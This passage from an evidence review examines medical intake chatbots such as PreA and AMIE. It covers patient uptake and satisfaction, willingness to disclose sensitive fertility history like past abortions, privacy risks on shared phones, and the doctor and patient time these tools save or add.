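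The check also depends on the patient reading carefully at the end of a long chat. All the patients in the AMIE study had English as their primary language, but only 55% said they were extremely confident filling in medical forms by themselves. Short statements in everyday words, one fact to a line, would be easier to check than a paragraph of medical prose. The pregnancy history, current medicines and allergies could come first, where a tired patient is most likely to read them. The chatbot should report an urgent symptom without waiting for this check, because a patient who closes the chat before approving the summary may never send it.

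## What patients will tell a chatbot, and whether they accept it

An intake chatbot can pass on only what the patient tells it. Research on patients' attitudes measures whether they would use a chatbot, whether they liked it afterwards, and whether they would tell it something sensitive. A fertility patient might start the chat, rate it highly and still not mention an abortion, so good results on use and satisfaction are weak evidence of disclosure. Most studies with real patients measure only use and satisfaction.

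### How many patients use a chatbot when offered one

Uptake can be low when the chatbot is optional. Li and colleagues, who surveyed Chinese hospital patients in 2025, cite earlier research on two Shanghai hospitals that introduced pre-visit chatbots. Six months later, 26% of patients used the chatbot at one hospital and 20% at the other. Newer chatbots may attract more patients.

Research studies have also enrolled only a minority of patients, usually an atypical one. *Beyond the Waiting Room* (Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 chatbot at a walk-in clinic in the Toronto area. Only about 4 of every 30 patients per shift (13%) took part, mainly because many of the others felt too ill. More than half of the 33 participants were aged 25 to 34, most had been to college or university, and none rated their own technical skills below average. Most said they would use the chatbot "most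 of the time" or "always" on future visits. But 17 of the 33 had unknowingly chatted with a medical professional posing as the chatbot, and their ratings were similar to the others'. The result therefore shows that young, educated patients who feel well enough to take part like the idea of a pre-visit chat, whether the replies come from a chatbot or a person.

The Boston study of AMIE had trouble finding volunteers, so Brodeur and colleagues raised the payment from $25 to $50 halfway through. Only 140 patients from 1,452 urgent care visits agreed by phone to take part, though many of the others did not qualify. Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. Of those who took part, 39% were 50 or older, whereas patients over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits.

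Acceptance was much higher for PreA, the chatbot in the Chinese randomised trial. Staff assessed 2,332 people, and only 194 opted out or failed to qualify before randomisation. The patients were already in a waiting room, and the chat took about three and a half minutes, compared with 10–15 minutes in Toronto. The entry criteria also favoured people who wanted a consultation or were willing to try PreA.

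Tao and colleagues asked participants after their visits about "future acceptability". PreA users averaged 3.79 out of 5 and the control group 2.81. This is a large difference, but the control group had never used PreA, so its score can't be a judgement of the tool. It may partly reflect disappointment with an ordinary visit, which lasted less than five minutes on average, or wariness of something unfamiliar.

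Patients do not always finish a chat they start. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for an appointment. The chatbot asks for some background, explains what to expect and suggests questions for the doctor, but it does not take a full history. Of 5,960 people who consented in the Google Health app, 1,656 started. The analysis covered 866 health conversations, of which participants completed 500 (57.7%).

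In the AMIE study, by contrast, 100 of the 114 patients who started the chat finished it. Technical problems, protocol deviations and exclusion rules account for the other 14, so apparently nobody quit from lack of interest. But those patients were being paid and had a physician on a video call, which makes it awkward to leave. A clinic that sends patients a link should probably expect a completion rate closer to Google's, or lower, since Google's participants had volunteered for research.

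Patients who don't finish a chat may miss the sensitive questions, which developers often put late. In the Toronto script, drug use and mental health were questions 13 and 14 of 15. If an infertility chatbot asks about abortion near the end, many summaries may lack an answer because patients never reached the question, not because they withheld the information.

Where the chat takes place also affects acceptance. In *Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots*, a German population survey, people aged 18 to 74 were generally willing to use AI for history-taking, but they approved less of a chatbot at home than of AI at the practice. The researchers suggest this is because patients at home need their own device and have no staff nearby to ask.

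### What users thought of it afterwards

Patients who use these chatbots generally like them. PreA users rated their satisfaction with the visit at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.41 in the control group, though some of that difference may be due to the chatbot's novelty.

The Chinese survey found a similar gap in ratings of the visit, with 4.15 for chatbot users and 3.76 for non-users. But these patients chose whether to use a chatbot, and the two groups already differed, including in health: 28% of users rated their own health as very good, compared with 14% of non-users. Adjusting for health, income and other characteristics reduced the gap from 0.39 to 0.30 points. Li and colleagues conclude that chatbots improve patients' experience, but the survey can't establish that. People who are comfortable with technology, or who already get on well with their hospital, may be more likely both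 to use the chatbot and to give high ratings.

In Google's randomised study, 74.0% of participants who used the visit-preparation chatbot were satisfied, compared with 62.0% of the control group, who used a chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. The trial therefore shows that people were more satisfied with a structured conversation than an unstructured one, but it does not show whether they would rather have talked to a nurse. Participants returned surveys for only 460 of the 866 conversations, and those who gave up halfway were probably less likely to respond.

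Tan and colleagues also compared patients' ratings with those of clinicians who read the same conversations, and found no significant correlation on any measure. A clinic that monitors only satisfaction scores could therefore not notice that its chatbot takes poor histories.

Patients in the AMIE study liked the chatbot but were less sure about trusting it with their information. Their general attitudes to AI improved after the chat (p < 0.001) and were still better after they had seen their doctor. But they answered the questionnaire after talking to the supervising physician, which may explain some of the improvement. Patients rated most aspects of the conversation favourably, but more of them chose a neutral answer on whether they trusted AMIE to keep their information confidential and whether it seemed honest and trustworthy. Fewer than 10% gave an unfavourable rating on any item, so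 few patients actively distrusted AMIE, and many probably had no way of judging. In follow-up interviews with 20 participants, some worried about privacy and wanted to know more about what happens to their data.

### Would patients tell a machine more, or less?

Patients might tell a chatbot more because it can't be shocked or disapprove of them, or they might tell it less because it keeps a record and they don't know who will read it. Patients at the Toronto clinic expressed both views. One preferred typing to talking in front of "a roomful of people", while another said typing felt like creating a "permanent record".

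#### Evidence that patients say more

In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier experiments that favour the first hypothesis. People who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. Observers also rated them as more willing to open up.

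In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental health disorders, several participants also said they had told an LLM things they had kept from a therapist. One found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with an LLM than with a therapist or GP.

These participants had already chosen to confide in an LLM, so we can't infer from them how many other patients would. More importantly, an intake chatbot sends the conversation to the GP, and their LLM did not. A patient may feel no embarrassment while typing and still hold back because her doctor will read the answer. But sending the answer ahead might also help her disclose, since she would not have to say it aloud. It is not known which effect is stronger, and studies of private chatbots cannot settle the question.

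#### Evidence that patients say less

Experiments set in medical consultations mostly support the second hypothesis. Alsaad and colleagues asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. The conversation was the same for everyone, but participants imagined it with a doctor in person, a doctor by computer or a chatbot. They then rated how willing they would be to disclose private information:

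| Imagined consultation | Participants | Willingness to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 98 | 4.78 |
| Doctor, by computer | 141 | 4.23 |
| Chatbot | 134 | 3.85 |

People were clearly more willing to talk to a doctor in person than to a chatbot. Their willingness to talk to a chatbot and to a doctor online did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), so part of the reluctance may be about typing rather than AI. But the experiment does not separate the two well, because many participants in the online-doctor group seem to have doubted that the doctor was human. When participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had chatted with a machine, that group averaged 5.12 and the chatbot group averaged 5.92.

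*Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* compared three arrangements across four medical disciplines. People were most willing to disclose information to a human doctor, less willing to disclose it to a doctor working with AI, and least willing to disclose it to AI alone. A doctor working with AI is the closest of the three to an intake chatbot. Who received the information explained about 33% of the variation in willingness, and the medical discipline only about 3%. Willingness was lowest in psychiatry, where stigma is often a concern, and the drop there was largest for a doctor working with AI. One would expect the opposite if chatbots made stigmatised topics easier to discuss.

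A Dutch experiment in *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) is more representative, because its 1,388 participants came from a panel drawn at random from the population register. Each participant imagined using an AI chatbot for a less sensitive condition and a more sensitive one, and they were less inclined to use it for the more sensitive one. Their willingness to disclose information depended mainly on their personal characteristics and how they saw the benefits and risks of chatbots, rather than on the topic. In the scenarios, people chose to consult a chatbot after seeing a doctor or psychologist, so patients might respond differently to a clinic's own intake tool.

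Beets and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people found chatbots the least acceptable source for a medical consultation overall, but more acceptable for stigmatised conditions than for others. Both hypotheses could therefore be partly right, since stigma may reduce people's preference for a doctor over a chatbot without reversing it.

All three experiments asked people what they would do without checking what they did. A better test would randomly assign real patients to a chatbot or a nurse, ask both groups about an event that appears in their medical records, and count how many mention it. None of the studies discussed here did this for abortion or sexually transmitted infections.

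#### What real patients left out

The closest thing to a real-world test is again from Toronto. *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans* (Li, Tauseef and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 45 walk-in patients to the same 15 questions. The patients used a GPT-4 chatbot, a fixed questionnaire or a chat with a hidden medical professional, and all of them believed they were using a chatbot. The study is not independent of the one with 33 patients, because the 16 people who used the GPT-4 chatbot are almost certainly the same in both. Both papers report the same breakdown by sex, age and education for them.

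The question about tobacco, alcohol and recreational drugs had some of the least satisfactory answers:

| | Questionnaire | LLM | Hidden professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer satisfactory | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 8 of 16 (50.0%) | 12 of 16 (75.0%) |
| Satisfactory after any follow-up | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

Every patient expected a chatbot, so beliefs about who was listening can't explain the differences, which probably come from persistence and wording. Across all questions, the professional followed up on 22 of 41 unsatisfactory first answers, while the LLM followed up on only 8 of 37. The groups are tiny and GPT-4 is an old model, but the result suggests that how a chatbot asks questions may matter as much as whether the interviewer is a machine.

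"Satisfactory" here meant clear, detailed, informative and relevant. The researchers did not assess whether answers were true, reasoning that patients have little incentive to give healthcare providers false information. That assumption is reasonable for earache but poor in a fertility clinic, where a true answer could end a relationship.

Patients also left things out without wanting to hide them. Some saw no connection between their family history and a simple complaint. Others kept their answers short because they thought a chatbot would not understand the detail. An infertility patient could easily decide that an abortion ten years ago is irrelevant. A short explanation of why the clinic asks would help, and the Toronto chatbot often gave one.

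In one exchange, a patient answered the mental health question with only "yes". The LLM asked for more detail and said the patient's privacy was respected, and the patient then named three conditions. The reassurance may well have helped. But an LLM can give such a reassurance whether or not it is true, so developers should write any privacy promise themselves and limit it to what the clinic can guarantee.

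### What is known about fertility patients

Very little of this research involves fertility patients. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* describes Cromack and colleagues' survey of 200 such patients, in which 55% supported AI in medicine generally but only 46% trusted reproductive care informed by AI. Patients wanted AI to support their doctor rather than replace the doctor. The survey covered topics such as how AI ranks embryos, so a clinic can't infer from it whether patients would give a chatbot their sexual history.

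Some doctors think men in particular might confide in a chatbot. In South First's *Patients are bringing AI diagnoses to fertility clinics* (2026), Ramya MR, a fertility specialist in Chennai, says many men hesitate to discuss sperm counts, erections or how often they have sex. She thinks AI lets them learn about these things privately first and could draw more men into fertility assessments. This is one clinician's impression, and it concerns general chatbots that don't pass what men tell them to a clinic.

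Surveys on sexual and reproductive health suggest that patients care whether they are communicating with a chatbot or a healthcare provider. In *Acceptability and Use of Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Chatbots*, a US survey of lesbian, bisexual and queer women of colour, 154 of 285 respondents (54.0%) had concerns about getting sexual and reproductive health information from a chatbot. Some feared that their sexuality or reproductive history would become public. Only 35 (12.3%) had concerns about texting a provider, and 14 (4.9%) about using an app to contact one. An intake chatbot both asks automated questions and gives patients a way to contact a provider, so a clinic may gain some trust by making clear that the chatbot belongs to the clinic.

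Respondents in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a survey about sexual health chatbots, were more comfortable disclosing sensitive health information than details that identified them. Unlike an anonymous advice service, an intake chatbot needs the patient's name, because the doctor has to know whose history it is. Patients may therefore tell a chatbot at their clinic less than their acceptance of sexual health chatbots in general suggests.

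There is very little evidence on pregnancy care. *Clinician and patient perspectives on digital technology platforms for healthcare delivery* reports interviews with eight patients receiving prenatal or mental health care, who expressed discomfort about AI chatbots. Eight people are far too few to estimate how common this discomfort is.

### An earlier abortion and a shared phone

Suppose a woman and her partner have been trying for a baby for two years, and she has never told him that she had an abortion before they met. The fertility clinic texts a link to its chatbot to the phone they share. Her partner may see the message first and suggest that they answer the chatbot's questions together.

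Liu and colleagues' infertility template asks about past pregnancies and abortions, for good reasons. An earlier pregnancy shows that she was once able to conceive, and an infection or scarring after a procedure could be part of the present problem. She has four options, and each has a cost:

| What she does | What the doctor learns | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers truthfully | The full pregnancy history | Her partner finds the chat on the phone, or the doctor mentions the abortion in front of him |
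| Says she has never been pregnant | A false history that looks complete | The doctor classifies her infertility wrongly and doesn't ask again |
| Skips the question | That something is missing, if the summary marks it | Her partner notices the gap and asks why |
| Abandons the chat | Little or nothing | The clinic sends reminders to the same phone |

Saying she has never been pregnant is the safest answer for her at home, but it is the worst one for her medical care. It may also be hard to correct, because if the doctor later asks her in private, she has to contradict a statement she typed and perhaps approved.

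She would face the same problem filling out a paper form with her partner in the next chair, or if a doctor interviewed them together. But a doctor can see who is in the room and ask him to step outside. A chatbot can do neither, and the written exchange may stay on the phone for weeks.

Features that help some patients could make this worse. PreA lets patients and caregivers share access, which can help a frail parent but is risky for this couple. It also accepts spoken answers, which other people in a waiting room can overhear. In the trial, specialists saw the report on the patient's own phone. If the couple share that phone, a partner might later find the report there.

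A clinic could reduce the risk fairly cheaply. Its text message could avoid mentioning fertility, and the chat could close without leaving a readable copy on the phone. Every question could include the option "I'd rather discuss this in person", because if only the abortion question had it, choosing it would suggest that the patient had had an abortion. Doctors could then see every patient alone for a few minutes and routinely ask about past pregnancies, whatever is in the summary. Clinics could also provide a private room and a device. The Toronto researchers did so, so their patients had more privacy than most people would at home. None of the studies discussed here tested whether such measures lead to more honest answers.

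### Patients the studies left out

The main studies with real patients excluded many of the people for whom these questions matter most:

| Study | What participants needed | Health-related exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| PreA | Ability to communicate by mobile phone, or a caregiver who could | Psychological disorders |
| AMIE | English as primary language, a patient portal account, and a laptop or desktop computer | Known pregnancy; mental health complaints |
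| Google visit preparation | English, and an Android phone with the Google Health app | Pregnancy; sexually transmitted infections; mental health disorders |
| Toronto clinic | Ability to read and write English, and at least 30 minutes before the appointment | Visits for existing symptoms, unless the patient was new to the clinic |

Some of these rules had good reasons behind them, such as that AMIE's developers had not tested it on psychiatric problems. But because of the rules, the reassuring results on acceptance come largely from people whom nobody asked about a pregnancy, an infection or an abortion. PreA's results do not fill this gap, because they give no separate figure for gynaecology or reproductive medicine, which may or may not have been among the 24 disciplines.

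Patients raised the excluded topics anyway. Google's researchers used an LLM to flag conversations about excluded conditions, had clinicians check each one, and removed 53 in all. One AMIE patient had to leave over a pregnancy-related concern. She may have told the chatbot something she did not want to tell the staff, which would support the first hypothesis, or the booking system may have recorded her reason badly. Either way, the rules ended the kind of conversation a fertility clinic would most want to learn from.

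#### Language, literacy and devices

The requirements also make it hard to tell how many patients would struggle with a chatbot. All of AMIE's volunteers had a suitable computer, yet about 7% of those enrolled could not complete the study because of device problems. Many others needed the supervising physician's help to get started. Older patients took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to report. Some of this difficulty came from the video call and screen sharing, which an ordinary clinic would not need.

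PreA is evidence that a simpler tool can reach more people. It runs on a phone, accepts speech and uses plainer language for patients who read poorly. About 15% of participants had no more than primary schooling, and 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan. People who used it alone took about as long as those with a staff member beside them (3.51 and 3.48 minutes), and consultations became shorter at every level of education. These results are encouraging for access, but an infertility history would need a much longer chat.

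Limited access and limited privacy often affect the same patients. When an adult in the PreA trial had no mobile device, staff contacted a caregiver. In a fertility clinic, the caregiver would usually be the partner. A woman who can't read the clinic's language may also have to ask her partner to translate, and then she can't mention an abortion she has kept from him. LLMs can converse in many languages, so a chatbot could let her answer without his help, but the two North American studies of intake chatbots tested only English. Until someone has tested this, such a patient needs a professional interpreter and a private conversation with a nurse or doctor. The clinic has to offer both without waiting for her to ask, because asking in front of her partner could reveal that she is hiding something.

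## Whose time is saved and whose is spent

Interpreters and private conversations take staff time, which an intake chatbot is supposed to save. The PreA trial is a good test of this because the researchers timed the patient's chat, the doctor's reading of the report and the consultation.

### PreA's time budget

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who did not use it. Tao and colleagues put the reduction at 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7–34.8%) and found shorter consultations in every subgroup they examined, including both hospitals and all income levels. Patients were randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not, so PreA almost certainly caused the difference. Specialists could tell which patients had a PreA report, and some may have worked faster because they felt prepared, but that would still save time.

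The doctor also had to read the report. This took 0.25 minutes (15 seconds) for a PreA report and 0.07 minutes (4 seconds) for the routine one with only age and sex. The patient's chat took 3.51 minutes. These figures give a time budget for one visit:

| Minutes per visit | Without PreA | With PreA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's chat | 0 | 3.51 | +3.51 |
| Doctor reads the report | 0.07 | 0.25 | +0.18 |
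| Consultation | 4.41 | 3.14 | −1.27 |
| **Doctor's total** | 4.48 | 3.39 | −1.09 |
| **Patient's total** | 4.41 | 6.65 | +2.24 |

The doctor saves 1.09 minutes per patient. The patient spends 3.51 minutes on the chat, and the consultation is 1.27 minutes shorter. The patient therefore chats for about 3.2 minutes for each minute the doctor saves.

This matters less to patients who would be waiting anyway. Those in the trial were in a waiting room, where waits averaged about 34 minutes, so most of them probably gave up only idle time. A patient who chats at home in the evening gives up free time, and a slow typist gives up more of it.

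In fifteen seconds, a doctor reading at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults, gets through only 60 words of a PreA report, which covers everything from symptoms to treatment recommendations. Many doctors probably read only the short summary. If a clinic wants its doctors to read the whole report, one more minute per patient would use up almost all of the time saved.

### Where the saved minutes went

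Doctors who save a minute per patient can finish earlier, spend longer with other patients or see more people. The doctors in Tao and colleagues' trial seem mostly to have seen more people. The researchers formed 80 pairs of doctors, one in the trial and one outside it, with the same specialty, type of shift, age group, sex and job title. Doctors in the trial saw 28.54 patients per shift and the others saw 24.76, a difference of 15.3% (95% confidence interval 3.4–27.2%).

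A rough estimate shows how this fits the time budget. At most two-thirds of the trial doctors' patients could have used PreA, because a third of participants were in the control group. Suppose that two-thirds did use it, and that all other patients took as long as the control group. Reading and consultations would then take this long per shift:

$$\text{Doctors in the trial: } 28.54 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3.39 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4.48\right) \approx 107 \text{ minutes}$$

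$$\text{Other doctors: } 24.76 \times 4.48 \approx 111 \text{ minutes}$$

The two groups of doctors spent similar amounts of time in total. If the trial doctors had seen only 24.76 patients, they would have needed about 93 minutes, 18 fewer than the other doctors. By this estimate, they spent about 14 of those 18 minutes seeing extra patients.

The two-thirds share is probably too high, though. 1,380 participants used PreA and 111 doctors took part, or about 12 PreA patients per doctor. Even if each doctor saw all 12 in a single shift, those patients would be only 44% of the shift's total. PreA would then have freed about 14 minutes, while the 3.78 extra patients would have needed about 17 minutes at the usual pace. If the 12 patients were spread over several shifts, PreA freed even less time in each.

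So PreA probably cannot explain the whole increase in patient numbers. Doctors chose to join the trial and were not randomly assigned, so those who joined may already have been quicker or busier. Tao and colleagues suggest that 15.3% might be a conservative estimate because not every patient used PreA, but they also point out that doctors can control their own pace. The arithmetic gives more reason to think the figure is too high.

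The result on waiting times is also weaker than it looks. Tao and colleagues report that patients waited about as long for doctors in the trial (33.54 minutes) as for other doctors (34.65 minutes), despite the higher patient numbers. But for this comparison they chose a different set of doctors, who saw the same number of patients per shift as the trial doctors, so the result can't show that a doctor using PreA can see more patients without longer waits. Similar waits at similar patient numbers are slightly disappointing for a tool that shortens consultations.

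At the end of their shifts, 60 of the 111 specialists (54.1%) saw PreA as a way to reduce their workload, while 86 (77.5%) thought it improved communication with patients. The lower figure for workload would make sense if doctors spent less time with each patient but saw more patients.

### Basu's objections

In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) accepts the shorter consultation as the most reliable of the three main results. The consultation times came from the platform and hospital records, while the other two results rest on ratings. Basu's objections are about what the shorter time means. Tao and colleagues' paper, though published before the commentary, answers some of them.

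#### Effort moved to patients

Basu argues that the headline figure leaves out the time patients spend on the chat, so part of the gain is work moved from doctors to patients. The time budget above supports this, because in minutes alone, the patient spends about twice as much extra time as the doctor saves.

Patients did not seem to mind, and those who used PreA rated communication as easier (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 in the control group) and their doctors as more attentive (3.87, compared with 3.36). Basu replies that patients may have been rating the novelty of the tool. Tao and colleagues give three reasons why this bias should be small: the ratings agreed with the objective measures, doctors' notes were similar in all groups, and consultations in the control group were as long as usual. Basu finds them reasonable but not conclusive. The second and third reasons barely address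 this bias, because patients could rate generously whatever the doctor wrote down.

Basu also worries about a two-tier system, in which poorer patients mostly deal with an algorithm while richer ones keep their time with a doctor. He sees an early warning in two subgroups, high-income participants and those visiting paediatric departments, who did not report significantly more attentive doctors after using PreA. This evidence is thin, because the paediatric comparison involved only 47 participants who used PreA alone and 39 who did not, and could easily have missed a real difference. The concern is still reasonable, because clinics with the fewest doctors have the most to gain from handing history-taking to a chatbot.

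#### Visits that were already very short

Before PreA, these consultations lasted less than four and a half minutes. Basu cites a review of 67 countries in which average consultation length ranged from under one minute to more than 22 minutes, with the shortest visits in overloaded health systems like this one. Cutting such a short visit by a quarter could remove repeated questions or the only moment when a patient would have mentioned something else.

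Tao and colleagues think the time saving is valuable because visits are so short, and overloaded hospitals could use it to treat more people or improve care. They also write that chatbots can move doctors' effort from routine data processing to more meaningful conversations with patients. The trial provides better evidence for treating more people than for more meaningful conversations. Consultations became shorter, and the patient numbers suggest that much of the freed time went to other patients. The remaining three minutes may have been better spent, but nobody recorded what doctors and patients talked about. Tao and colleagues accept that the saving may depend on the setting.

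#### Missing clinical outcomes

The trial did not measure whether doctors' diagnoses were correct, how long patients took to get the right diagnosis, how many came back or whether any came to harm. Basu considers this the most important gap, and Tao and colleagues agree that larger trials with longer follow-up are needed.

More return visits would also reduce the time saved. One extra visit of the usual length takes 4.48 minutes of the doctor's time, about as much as PreA saves on four patients. Return visits would therefore have to rise by about 24 for every 100 patients before doctors lost time overall, which seems unlikely. The more serious risk is harm to a few patients, such as a delayed cancer diagnosis, which would not show up in measurements of doctors' time.

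### Work that a chatbot creates

A clinic that introduces an intake chatbot has to read its summaries, verify and correct them, follow up unfinished chats and help patients with the technology. Of these tasks, PreA's time budget fully includes only the reading. The 3.14 minutes include any time doctors spent checking facts with the patient, but it is impossible to tell how much that was.

#### Reading and verifying

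Doctors in the Boston study of AMIE said they went from gathering information during the visit to verifying it. Verifying should be faster when the summary is right. A doctor can ask, "You've had one pregnancy, which ended in a miscarriage in 2022?" and move on within seconds if the patient agrees. If the patient disagrees, the doctor has to ask the question properly, work out what else might be wrong and correct the record, which can take longer than starting without a summary.

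The summary also has to arrive at the right time. Brodeur and colleagues found that some doctors considered AMIE inefficient because its report did not arrive when they usually prepared for clinic, so they had to review the same patient more than once. Because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's electronic health record, research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it to the doctor.

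Doctors did not read all of these reports. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those 60 they said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary beforehand. In those 16 visits, the patient spent time on the chat without saving the doctor any. The true proportion of unread reports may be higher, since a doctor too busy to read the report may also have been too busy to fill in the survey. When doctors did read the material, they found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits (75%).

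Brodeur and colleagues expect a direct connection to the health record to solve the delivery problem. It probably would, and it could also put the summary in front of doctors when they normally prepare, but they would still take as long to read and check it.

#### Correcting drafts for the record

Checking takes longer if the chatbot's text goes into the permanent record, because the doctor then has to correct details that might not matter during the visit. PreA kept its report on the patient's phone, so doctors didn't have this extra work. In the notes that Tao and colleagues examined, doctors had left blank roughly a quarter to a third of entries on history, diagnosis or tests.

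Using PreA's reports as templates, as Tao and colleagues suggest, would make these records more complete, but it might not save any time. A doctor who now leaves the history blank would have to spend time checking a draft. That could be well worth doing for the patient's sake, but a clinic should count it as new work.

A small trial in China should help to measure this. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) is a registered plan to randomise about 150 specialist visits to three groups of 50. In the first group, the AI summarises the history. In the second, it drafts the complete note, including a diagnosis and treatment plan. The third has the usual intake. The researchers planned to measure consultation time, the accuracy of the doctor's diagnosis, and whether doctors use, edit or discard the draft. The registry entry dates from January 2026, before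 the trial was due to end, and has no results.

This design separates the history from the suggested diagnosis, which PreA combined. But the trial may be too small. If consultation times vary as much as they did in the PreA trial, groups of 50 give only about a 70% chance of detecting a saving as large as PreA's. Any difference between the summary and the full draft is likely to be smaller, and so harder to detect.

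#### Unfinished chats and technical help

When patients stop halfway, the clinic must either contact them or start the visit with an incomplete summary. In the Google visit-preparation study, participants abandoned 42.5% of conversations with the structured chatbot and 41.1% with the simple one, so shortening or loosening the script may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues also discarded 835 of 1,957 recorded interactions because they were empty or not about health. People open a consumer health app out of curiosity, so a clinic's chatbot would probably collect fewer such interactions.

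Suppose that 100 patients at a clinic start a chat and 58 finish it, about the same share as in the Google study. At PreA's rate, the doctors save about 63 minutes in total. If staff spend more than a minute and a half on each of the 42 unfinished chats, the clinic as a whole loses time. It might still save money, because a receptionist's time costs less than a specialist's and automatic reminders cost almost nothing. But someone with medical training should check the unfinished chats for urgent symptoms, and their time costs more than a receptionist's.

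Patients also drop out before the chat begins. In Boston, 140 patients agreed by phone to take part, but 20 never completed the online consent form and 6 did not turn up for the chat. Routine care would need less paperwork than a study, but it also would not pay patients to take part.

How much technical help patients need depends on the set-up. Supervisors in Boston named logins, microphone permissions and screen sharing as the main obstacles, whereas PreA's interface resembled WeChat, the messaging app that hospitals in China already use for registration and payment. Patients who used PreA without an assistant had consultations as short as those of patients who had help. A clinic with a familiar interface can probably manage with one person in the waiting room to help the few patients who get stuck.

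Human review can also remain a burden when AI tools answer patients' questions. The ASCO Post reports on a trial that aims to reduce patients' anxiety and doctors' workload by having an AI system communicate with prostate cancer patients before surgery. The researchers now want the system to recognise questions it should not answer and send them directly to physicians, so that staff have less to review by hand.

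### When the chatbot also advises the patient

A chatbot can change the doctor's work through what it tells the patient, even if the doctor never sees the chat. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this effect, led by researchers at Stanford and Peking University, at a public hospital in Sichuan in June and July 2025. The chatbot answered patients' questions before a visit but sent no summary to the doctor. Patients who booked online with participating doctors had a 50% chance of being sent a link, and the main analysis covered 11,666 visits.

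Chen (2025) registered visit length as a primary outcome of the trial reported in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*. The published paper gives the average visit at the hospital as about nine minutes but does not include a result for whether the chatbot changed this. The trial therefore adds no evidence on consultation time, but it shows how a pre-visit chat can affect what happens next.

Among patients who received the link, the share of visits that ended with a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with a diagnostic test was 2.7 points higher. These averages include everyone who ignored the link, and patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had access. Assuming that the link had no effect on those who ignored it, the effect on actual users is the average divided by the share who used it:

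$$\frac{4.6}{0.17} \approx 27 \text{ points fewer prescriptions} \qquad \frac{2.7}{0.17} \approx 16 \text{ points more tests}$$

The conversations suggest why. When the chatbot mentioned a test, it recommended it without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 19.1% for ordinary medicines and 7.8% for antibiotics. Chen and colleagues also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, and all of them recommended tests more freely than medicines. The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a bad drug recommendation can lead to a lawsuit but an unnecessary test rarely does. Concern for patients' safety would produce much the same pattern, so the motive is uncertain.

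Someone has to order each additional test, read the result and explain it. Chen and colleagues did not measure this work, and fewer return visits may have offset some of it. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to come back within two weeks, though the difference was only marginally significant. Total spending did not change significantly.

The consultation may also have become harder. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with access to the chatbot intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. A doctor may need extra time to persuade a patient who arrives with the chatbot's opinion. But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records showed no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Among doctors who saw chatbot users, 24.8% reported that patients described their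 symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of other doctors, and clearer descriptions would save time if the effect is real.

These results matter for intake chatbots that also advise patients, such as AMIE, which presents possible diagnoses. In a fertility clinic, a patient who has read that she may need an X-ray of her fallopian tubes is likely to ask for one, and the doctor then has to arrange it or explain why not. A clinic that mainly wants to save time could avoid this by having the chatbot only take the history and leave diagnoses and tests to the doctor.

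### A long first fertility visit

The time PreA saved in its trial is hard to extrapolate to a first infertility consultation. Assuming a 45-minute visit, saving the same number of minutes as in the trial would shorten it by 1.27 minutes, which would hardly justify using the chatbot. Saving the same percentage would shorten it by 13 minutes. The trial gives no reason to prefer either figure.

The time saved depends on which parts of the visit a chatbot can replace. Suppose the history takes 20 of the 45 minutes, and examination, explanation and planning take the rest. With a chatbot, the doctor reads a summary of the 22 items in Liu and colleagues' infertility template in two minutes, then confirms each item with the patient in 15 seconds. This takes 7.5 minutes instead of 20, a saving of 12.5 minutes. If five items are missing or wrong, about as many as GPT-4o left out in the infertility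 simulation, and each takes an extra minute, the saving falls to 7.5 minutes.

If these invented numbers are roughly right, a fertility doctor could save more time per patient than PreA's specialists did, because there is much more history to take. The saving would depend heavily on the quality of the summary. A newer model that covered nearly every item would keep most of the 12.5 minutes, but a wrong pregnancy history could take several minutes to sort out.

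A chatbot would save less time than it did in the PreA trial if the clinic already sends new patients a questionnaire, which collects many of these facts before the visit. Spending a few minutes alone with each patient to ask about past pregnancies could use up much of the remaining time saved. The doctor may also have to compare the summary with old laboratory reports and letters from other clinics, which a patient's answers cannot replace.

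The patient would again spend about as much time as the doctor saves, or more. Twenty-two questions would take eight to nine minutes at PreA's pace of roughly 23 seconds per turn, or 15 to 22 minutes at the pace of the Toronto chatbot, which needed 10–15 minutes for 15 questions. Looking up dates and test results would add to this, and the partner may also have a history to give. Many patients might accept the extra time for a better first visit, since they have often waited a long time for it.

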